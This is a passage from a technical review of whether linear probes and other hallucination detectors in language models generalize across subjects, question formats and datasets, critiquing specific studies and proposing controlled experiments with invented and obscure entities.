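Changing both the subject and the kind of task sometimes does no visible harm. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained probes on plain factual statements and tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. In Llama-3.1-8B, these probes generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself. Training on the target dataset therefore does not always produce the best probe for it, and clean training examples may matter more than examples that match the test.

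### Medical exams with one change at a time

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) make the most careful attempt to separate the possible causes in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They paired each of 500 MedQA exam questions with its correct answer and one wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's wording, clinical shorthand and casual internet language. Four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters then judged whether each answer was medically correct, and a linear probe read the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

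The probes trained on textbook prose had a mean AUROC of 0.775 on new MedQA questions in the same style. The next table shows how far the AUROC fell after each change. The last column uses 0.775 as the starting point for every change, so the specialty figure is approximate because that test had its own baseline.

| What changed | Mean fall in AUROC | Advantage over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 | 11% |
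| Writing style | 0.10 | 35% |
| Question set, to MMLU-medical | 0.12 | 44% |
| Question set, to MedMCQA | 0.21 | 76% |

The probes lost about three quarters of their advantage on MedMCQA, although neither the broad subject nor the task changed. All three question sets are four-option medical exams, and the prompt asked for the same yes/no judgment every time. Wording doesn't seem to explain the loss, because the AUROC barely changed when Claude rewrote 100 MedMCQA questions as patient cases in the style of MedQA (0.559, compared with 0.561 for the originals).

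Mishra and colleagues conclude by elimination that the failure comes from how the exam writers constructed the questions, most plausibly from how they devised the wrong options. Another possibility is that the models know fewer of the answers in MedMCQA. A probe cannot detect a judgment the model cannot make, so a probe trained on such questions would learn little that helped elsewhere. This would also explain why probes trained on MedMCQA reached only 0.607 on MedQA.

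The estimate for writing style is less certain than it appears in the table. For each style, the researchers reported the layer with the best test score, which overstates the probe's performance. Under other rules for choosing a layer, the score fell by between 0.080 and 0.160. Style could therefore matter more than the move to MMLU-medical, though still less than the move to MedMCQA. The researchers also tested the probes on wrong options written by examiners, which a model may represent differently from its own mistakes.

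Even with these limits, the experiment suggests a possible cause besides subject and task, namely features peculiar to one dataset.

### When scores shift but the ranking survives

A detector can also appear to fail because its scores are higher on one subject than another. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) studied this with questions about multiplication, the dates of historical events, and how often a word appears in a list. Every response followed the same template, as in "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438," so the task format stayed the same while the subject changed. They created false answers by changing the number.

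They tested scores that need no training. One is the hidden score,

$$HS = \frac{1}{m}\log\det(HH^\top)$$

where H is a table with one row of hidden-state values for each of the m tokens. It measures how widely the hidden states spread out, and false answers tend to spread more. The other two are matrix entropy, another measure of spread, and the attention score, which measures how much each token attends to itself.

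Suppose a detector gives two correct multiplication answers scores of 1 and 2, and two false ones scores of 3 and 4. It gives two correct dates scores of 11 and 12, and two false dates scores of 13 and 14. The AUROC is 1 for each subject separately. In a mixed test, the correct dates score higher than the false multiplication answers, so the AUROC falls to 12/16, or 0.75.

More generally, suppose K subjects have the same number of answers and the same error rate, and their score ranges don't overlap. If $\bar{A}$ is the average AUROC within a subject, the AUROC for the mixture is

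$$A_{\text{mixed}} = \frac{1}{K}\,\bar{A} + \left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)\frac{1}{2}$$

In 1/K of the pairs, both answers are on the same subject. In the other pairs, the answer from the higher-scoring subject always ranks higher, and it is the correct answer half the time. The last column of the table applies this formula to the results for the largest errors.

| Score | Multiplication | Dates | Counting | All mixed | Formula |
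|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Attention score | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

The match is rough evidence, because each AUROC comes from whichever layer worked best in that column. But it suggests that differences between subjects outweighed the differences between true and false answers.

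Yeats and colleagues correct for this by comparing each answer with versions in which the number is changed by −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 or 5. They score each version and express the original answer's score as a number of standard deviations from the mean of the altered versions' scores. On the mixed set, which has the smallest errors, this raised the AUROC from about 0.55 to 0.96 for the hidden score and matrix entropy, and to 0.89 for the attention score.

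The correction must do more than make scores comparable across subjects, because it also outperforms the uncorrected scores within single subjects. On dates, the uncorrected hidden score reached only 0.66 for the smallest errors. Comparing an answer with similar alternatives seems to add information about which one fits best. Such alternatives are easy to generate for numbers, but a detector for biomedical answers would need a list of plausible wrong drugs or genes for every question.

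Linear probes can shift in the same way. If every hidden state in a new dataset moves by a vector d, each score becomes

$$\theta^\top(h+d)+b = (\theta^\top h + b) + \theta^\top d$$

If every score on a dataset changes by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the old threshold may become useless. This could explain why one of Cavus and colleagues' probes had a good AUROC on BioASQ but a balanced accuracy near chance. It can't explain Vaddi and Vaddi's results, where the AUROC fell within each test domain. Azizian and colleagues suggest that transfer fails because the hidden states of different datasets form separate clusters. By the same reasoning, though, separate clusters alone would not lower the AUROC.

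Choosing a better threshold can't fully make up for a poor ranking of answers. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on several datasets and chose thresholds intended to accept no more than 30% of wrong answers on an unfamiliar dataset. With the default threshold, the probes accepted 34% of wrong answers on average. The most cautious method cut this to 9% but also accepted only 24% of correct answers.

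### Training on many datasets

If a probe learns features specific to one dataset, training it on many datasets might make it rely on features they share. A feature that indicates false answers in one dataset and correct answers in another is of little use for fitting both.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tested this by training linear probes to separate true answers from false ones, using 49 datasets that cover 17 kinds of task. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was 82% accurate on that dataset but only 54% accurate, close to chance, on eight others. A probe trained on 41 datasets was 69% accurate on the same eight, even though none of its training sets involved the same kinds of task.

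They also added other datasets with the same task as the test set, and then training examples from the test set itself. The table shows the average accuracy of their logistic-regression probe in LLaMA-2-7B-chat for each kind of task.

| Test task | Trained on other tasks only | Plus other datasets with this task | Plus the test dataset itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual answers | 70.7% | 71.9% | 74.9% |
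| Sentence completion | 65.7% | 68.1% | 73.9% |
| Summarization | 72.3% | 75.5% | 93.0% |

Adding datasets with the same task raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points, while adding the test dataset raised it by 3 to 18. Like the medical exam results, this suggests that differences between datasets matter more than the type of task. The 93% figure for summarization is harder to interpret because Liu and colleagues had GPT models write many of the false answers. The probe might have recognized how GPT writes false summaries without detecting the falsehoods themselves.

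Training on more kinds of task generally raised accuracy, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. Someone building a detector could therefore improve on training with TriviaQA alone by adding a few examples from each of several other datasets. Still, 69% accuracy is modest, and the probes judged supplied answers rather than the models' own.

Azizian and colleagues had less success with the models' own answers. Detectors trained on six datasets still did much worse on the seventh, and a more complex detector with 16 specialized parts did no better. The smaller number of datasets may partly explain the difference.

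When trained on all seven datasets, the combined probe performed nearly as well as seven separate ones. It also performed about as well as a probe made by adding up the weights of the separate probes. Such a sum can work even if the separate directions have nothing in common, as long as each dataset's hidden states vary little along the other datasets' directions. The success of a probe trained on every domain, like the one Ying and colleagues built, is therefore weaker evidence for a shared signal than it first appears. Testing the probe on a dataset left out of training is a better way to check for a shared signal.

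### Looking for swings over follow-up questions

Deng and colleagues kept an ordinary probe, the SAPLMA detector, but used its scores differently. After the model answers, they ask it follow-up questions until the conversation has 20 responses, and they score each response with SAPLMA. They reason that a model whose first answer was false is more likely to contradict itself, which would make the scores vary more.

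Their measure, SpikeScore, is the largest second difference in the sequence of scores S₁, S₂ and so on:

$$\text{SpikeScore} = \max_k \left|S_{k+1} - 2S_k + S_{k-1}\right|$$

The scores 0.2, 0.3, 0.9, 0.3 give a SpikeScore of 1.2, because 0.9 is far above its neighbors. The steadier scores 0.2, 0.25, 0.3, 0.3 give only 0.05. Adding the same number to every score leaves SpikeScore unchanged, so it should be less sensitive to the shifts that Yeats and colleagues described.

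Deng and colleagues trained on one of six datasets at a time and tested on the other five. The datasets included trivia, multiple-choice questions, reading comprehension and mathematics. The table gives the mean AUROC over the six training sets.

| Model | Plain SAPLMA | ICR Probe | SpikeScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.569 | 0.746 | 0.747 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.576 | 0.744 | 0.786 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.571 | 0.738 | 0.747 |
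| Qwen3-14B | 0.579 | 0.744 | 0.787 |

SpikeScore performs much better than plain SAPLMA. But ICR Probe, which tracks how the hidden state changes from layer to layer, does nearly as well on the two smaller models and doesn't need a 20-turn conversation. SpikeScore also worked when the trained probe was replaced with perplexity, a measure of how little probability the model assigns to its own words. It raised perplexity's mean AUROC from 0.60–0.64 to 0.67–0.72, so part of the gain comes from the follow-up conversation rather than from the probe's training.

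Deng and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for transfer. Suppose SpikeScore averages 1 for correct answers and 2 for false ones, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.5. Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can fall far below its mean, then guarantees an AUROC of at least

$$\frac{(2-1)^2}{(2-1)^2+0.2^2+0.5^2} = \frac{1}{1.29} \approx 0.775$$

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the assumed means and standard deviations, which were measured on the same datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was slightly below 0.775 with three of the six training sets, so the assumptions can't hold for every test set.

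The plain probe's low scores are also somewhat uncertain. Deng and colleagues describe mixing the test sets as equivalent to averaging over them, but the example with dates and multiplication shows that this is not true of AUROC. If the 0.57 came from five mixed sets whose scores didn't overlap, the average AUROC within a set could be as high as 0.85. However, they describe the figures in their results table as averages across test sets, and if that is correct, this problem does not arise.

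Neither remedy shows whether a new subject or a new kind of task causes the failure. SpikeScore's test sets differ in both, and a method can reduce the failure without showing what causes it.

### An experiment that could separate subject from task

A decisive experiment would vary subject and format independently, using one model and one labeling rule. The same writers would prepare factual questions on general knowledge and on biomedicine, so that changing the subject would not also change the dataset. Each fact would appear as both a short-answer question and a multiple-choice question. The researcher would train a probe on each of the four resulting sets and test it on all four, keeping the facts used for training out of the tests.

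Of the 12 transfers, four would change only the subject, four only the format, and four both. If the subject causes the failure, the probes should do badly whenever the subject changes, even if the format stays the same. If the format causes it, a probe trained on short biomedical answers should do badly on multiple-choice questions about biomedicine. If the probes did well on both kinds of transfer, the most likely explanation for earlier failures would be differences in how the datasets were built.

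The results would need a separate AUROC ceiling for each question format, because lucky guesses count as correct. Suppose a model knows half the answers and guesses the rest, and a detector identifies every guess. With short answers, where guesses almost never succeed, the detector's AUROC would be close to 1. With four options, a fifth of the correct answers would be lucky guesses, which would limit the AUROC to 0.90. With yes/no questions, a third would be lucky guesses, and the limit would be 0.83. The AUROC could therefore be lower on yes/no questions than on short answers even if the detector identified guesses equally well in both.

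*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) used this design to study a different kind of probe, one meant to detect whether a model is taking a test or dealing with an ordinary user. When the researchers rewrote ordinary requests in the format of a benchmark, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting them in an academic tone had almost no effect. The probe had mostly learned to recognize the format, and it classified the requests correctly once the training data no longer linked format to context.

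Hallucination researchers could apply the same remedy by training one probe on short-answer and multiple-choice questions, with the same error rate in both formats so that the format no longer predicted the label. They could then test the probe on unseen yes/no questions to find out whether it had learned anything that holds across formats.

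## What questions about invented entities can show

Questions about invented entities avoid faulty reference answers. No training text describes a drug that doesn't exist, so any confident answer about one is a fabrication.

Questions about invented entities also leave less doubt about what kind of error a detector has caught, because a wrong trivia answer may repeat a mistake in the training data or a fact that has since changed. If hallucination is a general habit of guessing to satisfy the user, as Gao and colleagues argue, it should be clearest in answers to these questions, and a probe trained on trivia should detect it. Most of their probes score very high on such questions, but it is unclear what the scores measure.

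### How researchers invent the names

Bang and colleagues invent names for HalluLens in two ways. The first is to swap words between real names. They take the names of animals, plants and bacteria from a database of more than 145,000 taxonomic records, and the names of medicines from a list of about 250,000 products. They then check that each new name, such as *Penapis lusitanica* for an animal, isn't in the source. They make 2,000 names in each of the four categories.

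The second way is to have language models invent businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. Models often recognize their own inventions as fictional, so two models propose names and a third combines them, with the three taking turns in these roles. A web search then removes names that appear online. Three rounds of this give 1,950 names. A real shop with no web presence could remain on the list, but that should be rare.

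They then ask about each name in one of ten phrasings, such as "Can you describe the printer from the JetPrintIMIO brand?" A judge model checks whether each response treats the entity as real, and its labels matched human judgments on about 95% of 440 responses. Because a program can generate new names for every evaluation, the tested model can't have memorized the questions.

Gao and colleagues cite HalluLens when describing their own question set, NonExist. Their question about the manufacturer of volor pri octacap requires a single fact instead of a description, so the probe has a short answer to read. They do not report how many questions NonExist contains or how many concern medicines.

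### How often models accept an invented name

Bang and colleagues tested 13 models. The table shows how often six of them treated an invented entity as real. The last column shows how often the same six refused to answer short questions about real subjects, drawn from Wikipedia. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accepted invented medicines | Accepted all mixed names | Accepted model-generated names | Refused questions about real subjects |
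|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.3 | 19.8 | 6.6 | 83.1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 9.2 | 11.5 | 2.3 | 56.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41.8 | 66.9 | 14.8 | 20.0 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 90.3 | 94.7 | 78.0 | 7.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0 | 58.7 | 21.5 | 22.9 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 65.9 | 18.7 | 4.1 |

A low acceptance rate doesn't show that a model can tell invented names from real ones. Llama-3.1-8B accepted few invented entities, but it also refused 83% of the answerable questions. In an extreme case, the Gemma models declined to give information about any medicine, real or invented, so Bang and colleagues checked some of the responses and entered an acceptance rate of zero. GPT-4o did much better with model-generated names, accepting fewer than a fifth of them while refusing very few answerable questions.

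All 13 models accepted mixed names more often than model-generated ones, possibly because invented names differ in how unfamiliar they are. Mixed names reuse real words, so a model may recognize part of *Penapis lusitanica* even though the whole name is new.

### The results on NonExist

The next table gives the accuracy of the trivia-trained probes on NonExist in percent, with their TriviaQA scores for comparison.

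| Model | H-Neurons, NonExist | Random neurons, NonExist | H-Neurons, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 91.1 | 80.9 | 78.4 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 86.6 | 57.4 | 81.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 71.9 | 56.9 | 76.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 95.9 | 58.2 | 83.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.1 | 50.6 | 70.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.7 | 69.6 | 82.7 |
| Mean | 80.9 | 62.3 | 78.8 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that H-Neurons remain effective on fabricated questions and beat random neurons in every model and setting. The second claim is wrong for Llama-3.1-8B, where random neurons scored 7.5 points higher. Cavus and colleagues left invented entities out of their replication, so it does not test any of these figures.

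The high scores are almost as surprising as the low one, because four of the six probes did better on NonExist than on new questions from TriviaQA, the set they were trained on. Scores on NonExist also differ by 54 points between the worst and best models, compared with 14 or fewer on each of the other three sets. Fabrications may be unusually easy to detect in some models, or accuracy may measure something different on NonExist.

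### A test without correct answers

On TriviaQA, the faithful responses are correct answers. A question about an invented drug has no correct answer, so the test's builders must either leave out the faithful class or fill it with refusals and corrections ("There is no such medicine").

If NonExist contains only fabrications, accuracy is the share that the probe catches, and a detector that flagged every answer would score 100%. If it also contains refusals, a probe can score well by distinguishing responses that name a company from responses that apologize. Either way, the test includes no correct answers that the probe might wrongly flag.

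Gao and colleagues don't make clear whether NonExist contains only fabrications or also includes refusals. They write that they kept equal numbers of hallucinated and faithful responses for each dataset, but that passage names only NQ-Open and BioASQ. They also write that the probe reads only the span that states the answer. A refusal has no such span, which suggests that NonExist contains only fabrications, unless they marked refusals in some way they don't describe.

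They also left NonExist out when they tested the probes on base models and reported AUROC. AUROC requires two classes, so the omission would make sense if NonExist had only one. But base models mostly continue text and seldom refuse, so they might have produced no refusals even if the assistant versions had. The omission therefore doesn't show whether the assistant versions refused any questions.

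The scores fit either reading. If NonExist contains only fabrications, the 80.9% for random neurons in Mistral-7B means that the probe flagged about four in five answers. It could do this without distinguishing false answers from true ones. In training, half of the answer-token examples came from false answers, so a probe that had learned only to tell answers from filler words would give every answer a probability near 0.5. Strange drug names might shift the activations a little and push most answers over the threshold. The same shift could affect correct answers about strange but real drugs, which NonExist doesn't include.

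If the set also contains refusals, the 80.9% may mean that refusals are easy to recognize. Mistral-7B's probe also used about 160 neurons, a fairly large budget, and random neurons did better as the budget grew in the *NeuroActiSep* experiments. But the budget can't be the whole explanation, because random neurons scored only 58.2% on Gemma-3-27B, whose probe used about 240 neurons.

The 43.1% for Llama-3.1-8B is also ambiguous. Because the set contains only fabrications, the probe missed 57% of them, possibly because of a selection effect. A model that usually refuses will fabricate mainly when a name seems plausible, and those fabrications may look more like ordinary answers in the model's internal states. HalluLens offers some support for this. When Bang and colleagues placed invented businesses and events in real cities and countries, models accepted them most often in moderately well-known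 places. They suggest that models are most uncertain about their own knowledge of such places.

With refusals in the set, the score of 43.1% is slightly worse than guessing, but the difference may be due to chance. If Llama-3.1-8B accepted 4.3% of the invented names, as it did for medicines in HalluLens, 1,000 questions would produce only 43 fabrications. A balanced set would then have 86 responses, and guessing would score between about 39% and 61% in 95% of cases. The probe also had not been trained to give refusals low scores, because its training data contained none.

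A third possibility is that NonExist keeps whatever mixture of responses each model produced. If the models behaved as they did with HalluLens's medicines, a probe that flagged everything would score about 90% for Mistral-7B and 4% for Llama-3.1-8B. This could help explain why the score for Mistral-7B was so much higher. It can't explain the result for Llama-3.3-70B, where the probe reached 96.7% but flagging everything would score only about 42%.

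The random-neuron scores are weak evidence that NonExist is balanced. Four of the six are between 50.6% and 58.2%, close to the scores of random neurons on the three balanced sets, and nothing would keep them near 50% if NonExist contained only fabrications. This conflicts with the evidence from the answer spans. The number of refusals in NonExist, together with the probe's accuracy on each class, would settle whether the set is balanced.

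For now, the scores of 95.9% and 96.7% on invented entities are much weaker evidence for a general hallucination signal than the lower scores on BioASQ, where the probes had to distinguish correct biomedical answers from false ones.

### Whether the probe detects an unfamiliar name

Even if NonExist proved to be a fair test of whether a probe catches fabrications, every false answer in it would concern a name the model had never seen. A probe that detected unfamiliar names would therefore catch the same answers as one that detected falsehood.

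Language models contain a detectable signal of whether they recognize a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) collected basketball players, movies, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked two Gemma 2 models about each one's attributes, such as a movie's director. They called an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they excluded the rest.

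They then examined the hidden state at the last token of the name with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j\,d_j$$

Here b is a constant vector and each d_j is one direction. Its coefficient a_j, called a latent, is zero for most inputs. To find latents that respond to unfamiliar names, they compared how often each latent was active on the two groups:

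$$s_j = f_j^{\,\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\,\text{known}}$$

where f is the fraction of entities for which the latent is above zero. A latent active on 70% of unknown songs and 10% of known ones scores 0.60 on songs. They computed this separately for the four entity types and ranked each latent by its lowest score, so a latent that worked on songs but failed on cities would rank poorly.

The best latent for unknown entities was active on "Michael Joordan", the movie "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". A different latent was active on the real versions. The unknown-entity latents were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. These songs exist, so the latents must track what the model has learned rather than whether something is real.

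Such a latent is active before the model starts its answer, so it can't depend on whether that answer is true. It can still help predict errors, because models often get facts about unfamiliar things wrong.

The H-Neuron probe is applied later, to the answer tokens, but whether the model recognizes the name can affect those too. Ferrando and colleagues found that the unknown-entity direction disrupts the attention heads that normally carry an entity's attributes to where the model begins its answer. Gao and colleagues cite this work but do not compare H-Neurons with the entity latents, so nobody knows how much the two overlap.

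The problem may extend beyond NonExist. The trivia questions that a model gets wrong ten times out of ten probably contain more obscure names than those it gets right every time. A probe could learn to detect unfamiliar names from TriviaQA and then respond to rare genes and drugs in BioASQ. Its signal would generalize across subjects, but it would indicate that the material is unfamiliar to the model, not that a particular answer is false. Users of such a detector would get false alarms on correct answers about rare drugs and no warning of errors about common ones.

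The entity latents are unlikely to be the only source of information about errors, though. Ferrando and colleagues also found latents that seem to represent uncertainty and that predict wrong answers. They labeled entities "known" or "unknown" by whether the model answered correctly, so even the entity latents may partly reflect an ability to recall facts rather than just familiarity with a name.

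### Replications of the entity signal

*Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (Vicentino, 2026) looked for the same signal in Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model trained for reasoning. The best single latent separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814 (95% CI 0.731 to 0.898). A logistic regression on the neighboring layer's hidden state reached 0.887, but the difference was not statistically significant. Name recognition is therefore not limited to small Gemma models. Many hallucination detectors also have an AUROC close to 0.814, so familiarity alone could account for a good score on a test where known names mostly go with correct answers.

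It is less clear whether models use this signal to decide when to refuse. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-entity direction to the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B's chat version, the model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the known-entity direction made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player it would otherwise have declined to discuss. Vicentino found that steering Qwen3.6-27B with a single latent did not improve its refusals. Switching off 200 latents raised the share of wrong answers about known entities from 62% to 77% and cut the share of correct ones from 8% to zero. Because the model got so few answers right to begin with, this experiment gives little idea of how it behaves on questions it can answer.

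Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, offer an explanation for the strong steering results in Gemma. The added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state itself, far beyond the latent's natural range. They instead copied the latent's natural value from a question about an unknown entity into a matched question about a known one, and measured

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{\text{refusal rate with the copied value} - \text{refusal rate without it}}{\text{refusal rate for unknown entities} - \text{refusal rate for known entities}}$$

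where the rates in the numerator are for known entities. Suppose a model refuses 10% of questions about known entities and 70% about unknown ones. If copying the value raises the 10% to 13%, the ratio is 3/60, or 0.05. A ratio of 1 would mean that the latent's value was enough to produce the whole difference. Che and Li found that the published latents transferred only a small fraction of it.

These results weaken the claim that the latents control refusal, but familiarity remains a rival explanation for detection, because a probe can use a signal whether or not it affects the model's behavior. The results also suggest that recognizing a name and refusing to answer are partly separate inside a model. Che and Li cite related work in which detecting a fabricated entity and steering refusal involved different directions. A study of NonExist should therefore test for both recognition and refusal.

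### Controls that would separate the explanations

A high score on fabrications about invented drugs could come from a detector that responds to falsehood, to unfamiliar names, or only to whether the response is an answer or a refusal. The table shows how an ideal version of each detector would score other kinds of response.

| Response | Falsehood | Unfamiliar name | Answer rather than refusal |
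|---|---|---|---|
| False answer about an invented drug | high | high | high |
| Refusal to answer about an invented drug | low | high | low |
| Correct answer about an obscure real drug | low | high | high |
| False answer about a well-known drug | high | low | high |
| Correct answer about an invented drug, from a supplied document | low | high | high |

If NonExist has only the first kind of response, it can't distinguish the three detectors. If refusals were added, it could identify a detector that responds to unfamiliar names, but not one that recognizes refusals. Testing the other rows would require new questions.

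A researcher could ask "Who manufactures the medicine X?" about real but rarely mentioned drugs and compare the detector's scores for right and wrong answers. The drug names would be unfamiliar in both groups, so a detector that relied on the name would have an AUROC near 0.5. The researcher could also use the correct answers to measure the false-alarm rate, which NonExist lacks.

HalluLens has a set of 5,000 general questions that would suit a first attempt. They come from Wikipedia pages at ten levels of prominence, based on links between pages. Mistral-7B answered about 870 correctly and 3,740 wrongly, and refused the rest. Correct answers will be scarcer for the least prominent pages, but a researcher can generate more questions from those pages.

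*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) describes a more direct way to measure obscurity. The method prompts 36 models for what they know about a named entity, counts how many give at least one correct, specific fact that they could not have guessed from the prompt, and compares this rate with a floor obtained from synthetic entities. A drug just above the floor would be real but little known. For a probe on one model, however, that model's own knowledge of the drug matters, so the panel's average could only be used to make a first selection of drugs.

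The test should include correct refusals but report their scores separately from those of correct answers. Including mistaken denials would also help. A model that responds "There is no medicine called X" is right about the invented drug volor pri octacap and wrong about an obscure drug that exists. The wording is the same and both names are unfamiliar, so a detector that separated the two would have to use something besides refusal style. A plain "I don't know" wouldn't work for this comparison because it makes no claim about the drug.

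A question can contain an invented name and still have a correct answer. For example, the answer to "A pack of volor pri octacap holds 12 tablets. How many days will it last at three a day?" is four. If a probe flags that answer but doesn't flag it when the drug is aspirin, the name is affecting the probe's score.

Researchers can ask factual questions about invented entities if they supply the facts themselves. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, Roig (2025) fills a database with invented people, companies and agreements, then uses templates to turn the records into documents such as leases. Because the documents come from the database, every question has a known answer. Some models that were good at finding facts in the documents still fabricated facts that weren't there. Researchers could use the same approach to get correct answers, misreadings and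 fabrications from models about a single set of invented drugs.

The drawback is that reading a document is a different task from recalling a fact. A low score on a correct answer might only mean that the probe detects copying. The researcher would need to add well-known drugs with invented properties to the documents, so that the task stayed the same while the familiarity of the name changed.

Che and Li also compared questions that used an entity's common name with questions that used a rare alias. They were studying the known-entity latent, but the same design would work for a hallucination detector. For instance, sotorasib was known as AMG 510 during development. A researcher could ask for the drug's target under both names and keep only the cases where the model answered KRAS G12C both times. Any consistent difference in the detector's score would then come from the name, since the drug,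 question and answer are the same.

**Right and wrong answers to one question.** When a model sometimes says sotorasib targets KRAS G12C and sometimes says G12D, the question and the name stay the same, but the correctness of the answer changes. A detector that used only the name would give both answers the same score. Testing for this requires questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, like the trivia questions with mixed results that Gao and colleagues discarded.

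## What detectors may be reading instead of falsehood

A detector that responds to unfamiliar names can predict many errors without detecting whether an answer is false. Other features can mislead researchers in the same way. Some, such as the writing style of one dataset's false answers, help only on that dataset. Others, such as a model's failure to recall a fact, occur in every subject. A detector that relied on failed recall could transfer from trivia to biomedicine and still miss false answers that have other causes.

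### Clues in the question

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, studied detectors that predict an error before the model has answered. Such a detector can use question-side information, which would be the same for any model, or model-side information, such as whether this particular model knows the answer. They found three question-side clues in common factual datasets:

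- A model may know some subjects much better than others. On a set of simple facts called ParaRel, Llama-3-8B's accuracy within a subject tended towards 0 or 1, so a detector could do well just by recognizing the subject.
- Two-choice questions, like BioASQ's yes/no questions, are much easier to guess than open-ended ones.
- Some answer keys are incomplete. One lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so a program would mark "mathematics" as a hallucination. A detector can learn which subjects have this fault.

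To estimate how much such clues matter, Seo and colleagues use a subtraction:

$$A(\text{model side}) \approx A(\text{both}) - A(\text{question side})$$

where A is a performance score such as AUROC. If a detector scores 0.80 and question-side information alone gives 0.72, only 0.08 of the score comes from what the model knows. They conclude that existing detectors rely heavily on question-side information and that this reliance hurts them on unfamiliar data.

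The subtraction is rough, because the subject of a question is also a clue to what the model knows. Still, the conclusion fits the results of *No Answer Needed*, where classifiers that used only the question's text did slightly better than a hidden-state probe on TriviaQA but worse on new questions.

### Answers that the model did not write

Some datasets supply the answers as well as the questions. In *HaluEval* (2023), ChatGPT wrote the false answers on instruction. A detector tested on such answers may learn how ChatGPT writes when asked for a falsehood.

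Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tried to measure this problem across the field in *PARALLAX*. They ran 22 detection methods on Llama-3.3-70B with six datasets, and a few of the methods on eleven other models. They also computed a control score from text alone, with no access to the model. This score measures the similarity between two texts' TF-IDF word weights, which are high for words common in that text and rare elsewhere. The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B, and the last column gives the results for their own probe, which uses differences between the hidden states of four layers.

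| Dataset | Text control | SAPLMA | Their own probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general questions) | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| MedHallu (medical questions) | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Legal cases | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| RAGTruth (answers based on documents) | – | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| HaluBench (several domains) | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Some researchers conclude that much of the reported progress in hallucination detection comes from how the benchmarks were built. On HaluEval, a detector with an AUROC of 0.96 has done no better than comparing words.

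The text control is weaker evidence than it appears, though. The printed formula for an answer r is

$$s(r) = \cos\big(\text{tfidf}(r_{hal}),\ \text{tfidf}(r_{ref})\big)$$

where r_hal is the false answer to the question and r_ref the reference answer. The right-hand side doesn't depend on r. If a test included both answers to each question, they would get the same score and the AUROC would be 0.5. The actual calculation must have been different. If it compared each answer with the reference, it used the answer key, which no real detector has.

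In a second, more convincing experiment, Hussain and Kantarcioglu retested their probe on HaluEval's questions with answers that the model had generated itself, and the probe's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Part of the drop may be because these errors are harder to spot, but a detector for a deployed model has to handle them.

They put HaluBench in a different category, describing its answers as freely generated, and treat the 0.91 there as evidence that supervised probes detect real hallucinations. But only 900 of its roughly 15,000 examples, about 6%, are ordinary model responses, and these come from RAGTruth. Another 10,000 come from HaluEval itself. For the other four sources (DROP, FinanceBench, COVID-QA and PubMedQA), *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced HaluBench, reports that the correct answers are the datasets' own reference answers. GPT-4o produced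 the false ones by changing a reference answer as little as possible while making it contradict the accompanying document.

The 0.91 therefore belongs with the results on supplied answers. The probe may be detecting contradictions between an answer and a document, which is useful, or it may be recognizing alterations made by GPT-4o and ChatGPT. The score provides little evidence about whether the probe can detect a model's own mistakes.

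The overlap with HaluEval also helps explain the one good result in the *PARALLAX* transfer experiment. The probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.725 on HaluBench, while the 30 transfers averaged 0.504. That average is only weak evidence against transfer, because the probes for MedHallu, the legal cases and RAGTruth had no useful signal to transfer, scoring below 0.5 even on their own datasets.

### Recognizing the task

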